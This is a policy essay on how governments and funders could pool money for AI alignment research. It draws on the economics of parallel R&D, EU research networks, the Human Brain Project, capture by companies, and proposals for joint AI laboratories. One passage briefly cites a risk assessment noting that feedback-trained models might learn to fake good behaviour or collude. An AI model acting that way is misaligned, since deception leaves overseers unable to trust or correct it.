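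Parallel attempts are harder to judge. Only one of the teams may turn out to have been needed, but nobody knows in advance which one.

### Why one attempt may not be enough

The economist Richard Nelson studied this problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel work makes most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, doesn't know which design is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

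He published a fuller version in 1961, with an invented fighter aircraft as the example. Scherer (2011) works through the numbers in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once and at least one is good, it finishes a good one.

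With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The expected cost is therefore 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = $88 million, compared with $90 million for a single prototype. The last column below adds $1 million for each month of waiting, as Nelson did.

| Strategy | Expected cost, $ million | Expected time, months | Cost including delay, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
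| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building three prototypes at once is the best choice under these assumptions. Scherer objected that Nelson had ignored the option in the last row, which is to build one prototype, test it, and start another only if the first is poor. This strategy is the cheapest but the slowest, and it is better than the parallel ones only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. The same trade-off applies to alignment research, where results about current models can go out of date within a few years.

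It can be hard to predict which approach to a problem will succeed. When the US set out to build the atomic bomb, it began with five methods of producing the material for it, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, officials' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the favourites in December 1941, but the government cancelled the centrifuge production plant less than a year later. If the government had funded only its favourites, it might have ended up with no working method.

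### Teams that share an assumption

Every prototype in Nelson's example leads to a working aircraft eventually, whereas an alignment project may produce nothing usable. Suppose each team has a chance p of solving a problem. If the teams' chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n teams succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The middle column of the table uses p = 0.2. In the right-hand column, each team still has a 20% chance of success overall, but all the teams rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each team has a 40% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false.

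| Teams | Independent chances | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |

A fourth team raises the chance of a solution by about ten percentage points if its chances are independent of the other teams', and by about four if it shares their assumption. If all the teams share the assumption, the chance of a solution (right-hand column) can never pass 50%, however many teams the fund pays. At the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000, a fourth independent team is worth paying for if a solution would be worth more than about £4.4 million. If the team shares the assumption, the solution would have to be worth more than £10.4 million.

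A fund also doesn't need to start every attempt at once. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest plan over six rounds is to fund 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects, or 60 in all. But the funder stops after the first success, so on average it pays for only about 23. This is a reason to plan several rounds from the start, and to keep the first one small if the problem can wait.

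Existing alignment methods share assumptions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods train a model on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people make the judgements. The second method uses another AI system as the judge, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

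All three methods could fail under the same five conditions, for example if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. A fund that backed one team on each method would therefore have odds close to those in the right-hand column.

Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, have more complementary weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai also see promise in Scientist AI, the design that LawZero is developing. It would probably be less capable than its rivals, so competing companies have little reason to build it. Dung and Mai suggest that it could be built with public money instead.

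These are two researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and they aren't always consistent. For iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, the paper's table rules out deception and collusion as weaknesses, but the text says the method may be prone to both. The overlap among the three feedback methods is more convincing because those methods work in such similar ways.

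### Whether European networks reduced duplication

In 2002 the EU launched the ERA-NET scheme, from which Cofund later grew, partly to reduce duplication between national research programmes. The EU paid most of the cost of coordinating the networks, and the countries paid for the research.

An early review, *ERA-NET Review 2006* (Horvat, Guy and colleagues, 2006), credited the ERA-NET scheme with minimising "unintended duplication and redundancy". But the reviewers had only about two months for the work, and just 7 of the 71 networks had begun projects from joint calls by then. They also warned that overlapping networks could create a new kind of fragmentation.

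A later, larger evaluation drew on survey answers from 64 coordinators and 432 participants, and on 156 interviews. The European Commission's *FP6 ERA-NET Study* (2009) summarises it and reports that the scheme had relatively little direct impact on national programmes. Participants saw some reduction in duplication, but only 16% described the influence on national research policy as fairly high. Matrix-Rambøll's *Evaluation and impact assessment of the ERA-NET scheme* (2009) reached a similar conclusion from case studies of 15 countries, although France and the Netherlands coordinated some programmes better. The agencies mainly gained contacts and ideas from one another. For example, several began using international panels to review proposals.

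*An assessment of the impact of the FP7 ERA-NET scheme* (Doussineau, Harrap and colleagues, 2014), a survey of the next generation of networks, was more positive. It found that 32% of respondents reported new national programmes as a result of taking part, and 37% reported larger budgets for the network's subject, but it described the cooperation as ad hoc rather than structural. Larger national budgets do not show that there is less duplication, and may mean there is more.

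None of these evaluations appears to have compared the content of national projects before and after. They relied on the accounts of participants, who could see what their own agency had changed but not how much of its research a foreign agency was also funding. There may have been less waste to remove than the EU supposed. *ERA-NETs and the realisation of ERA* (Harrap and Boden, 2012) quotes a group of experts who doubted that duplication "exceeds what is necessary for competition".

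The networks' small budgets explain part of the result. In 2011 joint calls accounted for 0.37% of public research budgets, according to Doussineau and colleagues. Even if a tenth of all research were wasteful repetition and joint calls had none, the saving would be only 0.037% of public research spending. To save more, the networks had to change how ministries spent the rest of their research budgets.

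The ministries mostly kept their own priorities. They often used the networks to carry out existing national policy, and a majority of participants said that differences between national priorities were an obstacle. Harrap and Boden found that coordinators ranked running joint calls first among their networks' aims and coordinating national programmes, the scheme's main purpose, last. Of 528 participating organisations, only 243 named a national programme related to their network. Some of the others may have left the question blank, but some probably had no programme to coordinate. In those cases, a joint call could add new research without removing any duplication.

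### Research agendas that bind nobody

Alignment funders could use existing documents to divide the work. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, which grew out of a conference of AI researchers, sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 reviews the evidence on risks and safeguards for governments. AISI's research agenda is closer to a list of projects because it breaks alignment into problems that outside researchers can work on.

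No funder has to follow any of these agendas. AISI's agenda guides its own grants, but even its partners in the Alignment Project could score proposals by their own criteria. The European record suggests that an agenda alone won't change much. Participants in the survey by Doussineau and colleagues seemed to regard planning around a shared research agenda as their most important activity, but their cooperation was still ad hoc.

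A shared agenda could even make crowding worse if every funder picked the most attractive problem on the list. To divide the work, funders also have to tell each other which problems they have taken. Members of the Network did this with their open questions about testing, but they were dividing up short papers rather than research budgets.

### Where the research is crowded

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), the most detailed recent survey of the field, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about AI safety. Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and alignment training. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

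Theory's share fell because the number of safety papers grew almost fortyfold while the number of theory papers barely changed. The totals imply about six theory papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Silva also treats shares from years with fewer than 50 safety papers, such as 2020, as unstable.

A topic's share of papers doesn't prove that its research is duplicated or neglected. Interpretability has a large share but covers many separate questions. The count leaves out workshop papers and anything else published outside the ten conferences, and some topics may be small because they are unpromising. Still, a funder deciding between a hundredth interpretability project and a tenth theory project has some reason to look harder at the theory project. The Alignment Project has done this to some extent, with grants for mechanism design and game theory.

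Maps also depend heavily on definitions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, covers many of the same conferences as Silva's study but uses a broader definition of safety. Among the papers in both studies, Roytburg and Miller labelled 1,882 as safety research, and Silva's method classified only 27% of those as safety. Two funders using different maps could disagree about which topics are neglected.

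Silva's main concern is a gap between safety research and AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and just eight safety papers mention race. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) describes a similar split. Ethics papers concentrate on bias, fairness and the effects of AI on people, while most work on models' internal mechanisms appears only in safety papers. Researchers in fields this far apart are unlikely to repeat each other's work, but both groups may overlook some questions, such as whether a safety filter works equally well for speakers of different dialects.

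### Experiments that companies don't publish

Researchers can't learn from conference papers what AI companies have tried and kept to themselves. If an alignment method fails, a company has little reason to write it up. If the method works and also improves the product, the company may prefer to keep it from competitors. A university team could then spend a year's grant on an idea that a company abandoned two years earlier.

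Nobody outside the companies can know how often this happens. It is probably a bigger problem for alignment than for most publicly funded research, because the companies employ many of the field's researchers and have the largest models to experiment on.

A public funder could ask companies in confidence whether they have already tried the ideas on its shortlist. AISI is well placed to do so, since several developers support the Alignment Project. But a funder shouldn't reject a proposal on a company's word alone, because the company may have tested the idea badly or on an older model, or may not want an outsider to pursue it.

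### Registers, shared tools and rival approaches

The simplest way to reduce unintentional duplication is a register of grants. Horvat and colleagues recommended a common data format and website for the ERA-NETs in 2006, and the EU later built a database called NETWATCH, but it remained far from complete. In *Measuring progress in transnational coordination of research programming in Europe* (2015), Haegeman, Doussineau and Boden estimated that the networks in NETWATCH accounted for about 10% of the national research money that countries coordinated across borders. They wanted a constantly updated map of public research that included universities and regional authorities.

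Alignment funders could start by listing their grants in a spreadsheet, since the Alignment Project and Canada's CIFAR programme have announced fewer than 80 between them. Each entry would need to give the project's method and main assumptions, because a topic such as "interpretability" is too broad to show whether two projects duplicate each other. Funders would also have to compare shortlists before awarding grants to avoid paying for the same work twice. If one employee maintained the spreadsheet at £100,000 a year, preventing one duplicate grant of the Alignment Project's average size every four and a half years would cover the cost.

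Shared software, such as AISI's Inspect, saves money more directly. But a fault in a shared tool can give everyone who uses it the same wrong answer, so institutes should still check important results with separate code.

Publishing failures would help prevent repetition that a register can't catch. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes standards for the field that draw on studies of selective reporting, which means publishing successes and leaving out failures. In a pilot count of ten papers, alignment researchers acknowledged limitations in general terms but rarely gave a structured account of their uncertainty. Ten papers are too few for a reliable estimate, but funders don't need one before asking for better reports. The Alignment Project pays its grants as teams report progress, so it could require a short public account of what didn't work before the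 last payment, with exceptions for dangerous findings.

A fund can also choose rival approaches deliberately. Suppose it already supports two teams that share the assumption in the earlier table, which gives the fund a 32% chance of success. A third team with the same assumption, and a 20% chance on its own, would raise this to 39%. A team with an unrelated approach and only a 12% chance would raise it to 40%. The weaker proposal would add slightly more to the fund's chance of success, but a panel that scores each proposal separately would reject it.

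The atomic bomb programme could keep several methods going because one government oversaw them all. Separate countries would have to agree on who takes which approach, and each would have to accept that its approach will probably fail. They would accept this more easily if they agreed in advance to share whichever approach works.

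## Capture by companies, host countries and established researchers

A government must trust whoever divided up the work before it will take on a research approach that will probably fail. Capture would undermine that trust. An interested party can steer a programme by writing the research agenda, controlling something the researchers need, or sitting on the panels that choose projects.

People with a stake in a field tend to know it best, so a programme that excluded them all would make bad decisions. The table distinguishes ordinary influence from capture.

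| Route | Influence | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | A company suggests a topic, and independent reviewers agree that it matters | The fund keeps choosing topics that suit the company over ones its reviewers ranked higher |
| Scarce inputs | A company gives computing time to whichever projects the fund selects | Researchers avoid a question because the company might cut them off |
| Panels | A panel member argues for her field and leaves the room when her own proposal comes up | Panel members award money to their own laboratories ahead of better proposals |

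To show capture, a critic needs evidence that an interested party changed a programme's decision, and that the change helped that party and harmed the programme. A published ranking by reviewers with no stake would help most, because anyone could compare it with the awards. A conflict of interest is weaker evidence, since it shows only that someone had the opportunity to influence the decision. A choice of topics that suits an industry is weaker still, because the public may want the same research.

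### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 the European Commission's digital department began planning a competition for "flagship" projects worth about €1 billion each. It wanted Europe to catch up with the US in computing at least as much as it wanted new science. That year Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), told an audience that he could simulate the human brain on a supercomputer within ten years.

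Markram's Human Brain Project won in January 2013, along with a project on the material graphene. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, a jury of 25 picked the two from six finalists. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, and the others came from different fields. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision, saying this protected them from repercussions.

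Markram and two other scientists then controlled the project's board of directors, which divided the money among 112 institutions. The board's decisions benefited several members' own projects, including Markram's. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, Markram also belonged to every advisory board, reported to those same boards, and appointed members of the management team.

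In June 2014 the project submitted a plan for its next phase that dropped a neuroscience subproject and 18 laboratories. Neuroscientists responded in July with the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which more than 800 scientists eventually signed. They asked for a transparent review of the project's science and management. If they didn't get one, they wanted the Commission to give the money to individual researchers, for example through the ERC. They also pledged to boycott the "partnering projects", which were supposed to supply half the budget, about €50 million a year, mostly from national funders.

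The critics had interests too, since they could hope to win some of the grants they wanted the Commission to offer instead. But in March 2015 a mediation committee of 27 scientists, from inside and outside the project, agreed with them on almost every point, with two members dissenting. Its report is the source for the conflicts of interest described above. The committee also said the project should set achievable goals, concentrate on fewer activities, bring back cognitive neuroscience and open part of the budget to outsiders. Days earlier, the Commission had released a review in which another secret panel demanded changes but was much less explicit about the governance problems.

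The reform came in late 2015. Science|Business' *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract* (2015) reports that a 22-member governing board replaced the three-person executive committee. The cognitive subproject returned, and every group had to reapply for funding every two years. Four new projects, chosen in a more open competition, received €8.9 million over two years. If the core budget was about €50 million a year, as the protest letter assumed, these projects received about 9% of it.

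Peter Dayan of University College London, one of the mediators, said the Human Brain Project had adopted much of the advice on governance but only a "comparatively minor-to-modest fraction" of the advice on science. The final assessment, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), says instead that the project responded "in full". Pipa and colleagues could consider eight more years of changes, but they were writing for the European Commission, which had chosen and funded the project.

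When the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, it had received €607 million from the EU and involved more than 500 researchers. It had produced over 3,000 publications, a detailed digital atlas of the brain, a model of epileptic seizures that surgeons were testing in a clinical trial, and a shared research platform called EBRAINS. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* points out that the project did not simulate a whole human brain. Pipa and colleagues praise the results but add that the early dispute still partly divides the field. These results don't show what the same money would have achieved if it had been spent on individual grants, as the protesters had suggested.

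The board members' funding of their own projects is strong evidence of capture, although there is no public ranking to show that they passed over better work. The removal of the neuroscience subproject is more ambiguous evidence. The original grant proposal had promised a computing infrastructure for brain research, so an official who wanted a computing project might have thought the cuts kept the project to its original plan.

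The American BRAIN Initiative met similar scepticism when it began in 2013. Officials paused it for a year while 15 brain experts held public workshops to define it, and many teams then competed for grants through ordinary peer review. Scientific American credits this openness, and the lack of a single scientific vision, for the initiative's smoother start. The graphene flagship also avoided controversy, but its task was easier because its researchers already knew the material and had to find uses for it. Alignment research is more like brain research because nobody knows which approach will work. Giving control to the champions of one approach would therefore be especially risky.

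### The Innovative Medicines Initiative

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) was designed to give companies a role in setting its agenda. IMI was a partnership between the European Commission and EFPIA, the European drug companies' trade association, and ran in two phases from 2008 to 2020. The EU paid its share in cash, while the companies mostly contributed in kind, for example with their scientists' time.

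Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *More private than public* (2020) that industry dominated every stage of IMI's planning, from the long-term research agenda to the work programmes and the topics of individual calls. It says that IMI's scientific committee did little to correct the imbalance and that civil society was largely absent. If this is right, honest reviewers couldn't have fixed the problem, because they could choose only among proposals on topics that the companies wanted.

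The campaigners, who worked with the charity Global Health Advocates, compared IMI's projects with public research priorities. According to the trade news site Fierce Biotech, they concluded that IMI neglected HIV/AIDS and tropical diseases of the poor while "investing heavily in high profit areas" where companies already spent a lot. Corporate Europe Observatory's *New reports* (2020) adds epidemic preparedness to the neglected subjects. *The Innovative Medicines Initiative* (2022), from the drug bulletin Prescrire, repeats the campaigners' complaint that companies did not have to make the resulting products affordable.

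The campaigners also criticized how IMI accounted for contributions in kind. These are hard to check because the contributor knows their cost much better than anyone else. A company that values a scientist's day at €1,000 instead of €700 increases its apparent contribution by 43% without doing any more work.

EFPIA called the report "biased" and replied that IMI's 100-plus projects had produced 69 new drug targets, 35 of them validated, and 193 new definitions and mechanisms of disease. These numbers suggest that IMI did useful research, but they aren't evidence against the charge about topics, because IMI could have found all 69 targets while studying only what the companies chose.

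The campaigners' comparison also has a weakness, because topics missing from IMI's work may have been covered by other European research. The EU had a separate partnership for clinical trials in Africa on HIV, malaria and other diseases of poverty. A better test would be whether the companies would have done the same research without public money. If they would have, the EU was subsidising them, even if the science was excellent. Otherwise, IMI may have bought something the public wanted by letting companies choose among useful topics.

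The EU kept the model for IMI's successor, the Innovative Health Initiative, which started in November 2021 and added makers of medical devices, diagnostics and digital tools as private partners. Drug companies now have to bargain with these industries over the agenda, but public-interest groups have no more power than before.

### Company money in alignment research

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon support the Alignment Project, and OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said in the UK government's announcement that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions and approaches, which is a good reason to fund outside researchers.

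At least two of the project's seven advisers have ties to AI companies. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, although the government's list gives only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. These ties may not have affected the awards, but readers of the list would want to know about the board seat.

The awards show little sign of capture. A company trying to steer the fund towards its own products would probably not have started with mechanism design or particle physics. LawZero also received a grant for Scientist AI, a design that competing companies have little reason to build.

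It is harder to tell whether companies have shaped the research agenda. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance lists two priority questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A proposal to study whether companies should build such systems at all would probably have been out of scope. This narrow scope suits the companies, but it also follows from the meaning of "alignment", so it is poor evidence that they arranged it.

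There appears to be no study of how company money has affected the choice of alignment topics. AISI could make one possible by publishing anonymised scores along with the source of each grant. Researchers could then compare projects that companies funded with equally ranked projects they passed over, much as Hünermund and Czarnitzki did with national budgets in Eurostars. If companies consistently avoided, say, projects that tested their own safety claims, that would be evidence that their money affects which topics get funded.

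### Credits for a biosecurity laboratory

Companies will have a much larger role in the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the government's contribution at £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support. The two companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the total.

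A credit is worth less to the laboratory than cash because only the company that issued it will accept it. It probably also costs the company less than its face value. If the two companies spent 40p on computing for every £1 of credit, the full £200 million would cost them £80 million, less than the government is paying.

The laboratory will probably build its tools around the models it gets free, and would have to redo some of that work if it switched suppliers. It might also discover that a supplier's model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The government plans to set up the laboratory as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and will give details of the committee later. Those details should include who decides whether to publish such a finding.

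The case for accepting the credits is still strong. The companies have the most capable models, a large share of the computing power and many of the experts, so a laboratory that refused their help would have to work with weaker tools. Alignment researchers who can study only old or small models may solve problems that the leading models don't have. Companies also have their own reasons to want AI systems that follow instructions, so their interests overlap with the public's more than a drug company's interests overlap with those of patients who can't afford its drugs.

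### When Washington controls access to the models

AISI tests leading models before release because developers let it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make developers allow this testing, and that only legislation could give it that power.

In 2026 the US government took more control over who could use new American models. In June OpenAI restricted the release of one at the Trump administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). CNBC reported in July that officials were deciding which organisations could have the latest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

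In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had tested them. An official explained that this was "because they're American companies," according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model for testing.

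The administration reversed its request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first news of the request and the news of the reversal. It was probably longer, since Anthropic had held back a model before the request became public.

The US isn't a partner in the Alignment Project, yet it could cut off a British institute's access to models by asking two companies. This episode affected testing but did not stop any alignment grants. Theory and experiments on open models could have continued in any case. But a joint programme built around unreleased American models would be at risk however carefully its members divided the votes.

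### When the host government changes course

The government that runs a fund can also redirect it. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's new duties included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

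An elected government is entitled to redirect its own agency, so neither change was capture in the ordinary sense, but such changes become a problem when other countries rely on the agency. The Alignment Project opened five months after the British change, so alignment research fitted the new remit. A joint fund for research on biased algorithms might have had to find another agency to run it, and its foreign partners would have had no say in the British decision.

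The same thing could still happen to alignment funding. AISI is not running a second round of the project in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, advise AISI to concentrate its technical staff on work that only it can do and to avoid, for example, becoming a research funder. If British ministers agreed, Canada and Australia would have to find or create another organisation to choose projects.

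The Human Brain Project had a different problem with its host country. EPFL led the project from Switzerland, and the EU downgraded Switzerland's part in its research programme after the Swiss voted for immigration quotas in early 2014. The reformed project planned to create a separate legal entity so that no single institution would have too much control. Such an entity can survive one member's change of policy only if it has money that the member can't withdraw at short notice.

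### Safeguards and how well they have worked

The simplest safeguard is a published rule that nobody may vote on money for their own institution. The Human Brain Project shows what can happen without one. Outsiders can't easily enforce such a rule if they don't know who was on the panel, and AISI hasn't named the people who made its final selection. The Commission's worry about repercussions is reasonable, but a funder can name its panel after making the awards without revealing who reviewed which proposal.

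A fund can also choose reviewers from outside the countries that pay, as NordForsk does when it uses international experts. This reduces national favouritism. It does less to limit company influence, because many of the best alignment reviewers outside the UK, Canada and Australia are in the US, and some of them have worked for the companies concerned. A fund that rejected everyone with a past connection to those companies might end up with a panel like the flagship jury, whose members had little to gain but mostly came from other fields. A fund would keep more expertise by asking reviewers to declare their ties and excluding them from proposals where those ties create a conflict of interest.

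Capping companies' contributions would reduce the money available for research. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the Alignment Project would have had £21.4 million. If no company could provide more than 10% of the total, OpenAI could have contributed only about £2.4 million of a £23.8 million total. The fund would have lost £3.2 million, or about seven average grants. A cap also wouldn't limit other kinds of dependence. A company that pays nothing but provides the only model suitable for an experiment may have more power than one that pays a fifth of the budget.

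A programme need not turn away a company's money if the gift is untied, meaning that the donor gives up any say over its use. OpenAI's late contribution to the first round came close to being untied. Even with an untied gift, managers who hope for another next year have a reason to keep the donor happy. A company could remove much of this pressure by pledging several years' money at once, before anyone has chosen the topics.

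Governments can also give themselves a legal right to examine models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. A similar British law would make AISI less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it wouldn't settle a conflict with the US government. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments could delay its British release. A right to test a model also doesn't give university researchers the months of access to its internal workings that some alignment experiments need.

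Outside review has the best-documented record, and its results are mixed. The mediators' report led to real changes at the Human Brain Project, but only after hundreds of scientists had threatened a boycott. According to Scientific American, the Commission began to mention governance problems only after the protest letter. By then the project was already receiving money and national funders had become wary. Research Professional News reported that the mediators found national agencies reluctant to join as partners.

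Neuroscientists could protest because most of them had other sources of funding. Alignment researchers have fewer, since many depend on a few public funds, philanthropic donors and AI companies, and some hope to work for those companies later. They may keep quiet about a problem that neuroscientists would have protested against, so an alignment fund needs to schedule outside reviews in advance instead of waiting for complaints.

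## How a pooled alignment fund could be built

The founders of an alignment fund could write its rules, including those for outside reviews, into the agreement before anyone applies for money. No one appears to have published a detailed plan for a fund through which several countries would support only alignment research. The closest proposals are for laboratories that would build powerful AI systems as well as study how to control them.

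### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Stanford HAI's 2022 white paper, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, argued for an AI research institute shared by like-minded countries. Later proposals are more ambitious. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a European institution for "trustworthy" general-purpose AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little to keep up with the US and China on their own. The largest government plan is the European Future AI Lab, which should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

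| Proposal | Members | Budget | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (2025) | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Joint undertaking, the type of EU body that runs EuroHPC |
| Bridge-power partnership (2025) | Not named | No total | Left to the founders |
| European Future AI Lab (2026) | European countries and companies | Over €1 billion to start | Public-private venture |
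| Alignment Project, for comparison | The UK, Canada and Australia, with companies and philanthropies | £27 million | Programme of a British agency |

CERN for AI would cost about a thousand times as much as the Alignment Project, but about €25 billion of that would go on data centres. Only one of its four research areas, on how models work and how reliable they are, is close to alignment. The other three are applications, hardware and scaling up promising systems. An earlier report, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, recommended several separate research bets on trustworthy AI, which fits Nelson's argument for parallel attempts.

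Petropoulos and colleagues chose a joint undertaking partly for speed. EuroHPC began work 10 months after it was proposed, whereas CERN's founders needed almost three years. But EuroHPC then missed its recruitment target, with only 36 staff, and attracted almost none of the private money it expected. Their proposed CERN for AI would need both specialists and private partners. It would also give programme directors wide freedom to choose projects. This avoids having to wait for unanimity, as ITER does, but the Human Brain Project went wrong because a few people controlled the money. The proposed expert boards would only advise, so they might not be able to stop a bad decision.

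Others disagree about the legal form. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, argue that the EU's current initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI. They want a research centre founded by treaty and under public control, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*. Both sit on the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, whose members might expect to benefit. Kimmo Koski, who runs a Finnish computing centre, advised the EU to build on EuroHPC instead of "reinventing the wheel", as Research Professional News reported in *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025). A treaty would better protect a laboratory from changes of government, but Koski's approach would give researchers access to computing sooner, which probably matters more for alignment experiments on current models.

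The bridge-power partnership would let members contribute money, computing, data or staff and receive access in proportion to their contributions. EuroHPC already does something similar with computing time. Abecassis and colleagues also want a few core sites and fast decisions, which would avoid some of ITER's problems. Their argument that the partnership would have enough talent is weaker. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the US and China, but this includes people who left for American companies years ago and may not want to return.

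Money is another difficulty. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and some forecasts they cite are much higher. The European Future AI Lab's first €1 billion would cover less than half of one run in the year the lab opens. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers can't match the US or China across the whole range of AI technology. But €1 billion would be a very large budget for an alignment fund, because the fund wouldn't need to train a leading model.

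A laboratory that competes with the leading companies might neglect alignment for the same reasons they do. Abecassis and colleagues present responsible development as a goal and a way to attract researchers, but they also promise members stronger economies and armed forces. If a safety test might delay a new model, those members would have reasons to skip it.

Two other proposals depend on much closer cooperation. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy of CIGI, a Canadian think tank, discuss a joint international laboratory as a response to the risks of highly advanced AI, according to PYMNTS. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a project with an effective monopoly on building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). European research policy offers no precedent for such a monopoly. ITER shows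 that rivals can share a laboratory, but none of them urgently needed what they were building.

### What governments offered in 2026

The Network could become a funder if its members gave it a secretariat and a grant budget. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, covers both a secretariat and joint funding. A secretariat would be cheap. If six staff cost £100,000 each, ten members could pay £60,000 apiece or divide the bill by national income, as CERN does. The secretariat could keep joint tests going when members' attention drifts, but it couldn't fund alignment research without a grant budget.

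Governments made three major statements about AI safety in the autumn of 2026, none of which included a joint research fund. In September, the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and check compliance, as Stanciuc reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, nine governments and nine companies promised a common framework for testing models and a public repository of test tools and results, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Three weeks later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's G20 presidency and offered AISI's expertise to other countries, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

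The signatures are a poor guide to which governments would pay for research. Of the three governments that already fund alignment research together, Canada signed both the September call and the Paris declaration, Australia signed only the call, and the UK signed only the declaration. A research fund could start without the US or China, although Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain's G20 plan needs the support of both.

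AISI's leaders had given Burnham a good reason to start a pooled alignment fund. In a letter dated 29 November, they told him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

A request from inside the industry is closer to a research programme. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted governments to prepare the tools, not to slow development immediately, as thezvi points out in *Frontier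 Lab Employee Open Letter*.

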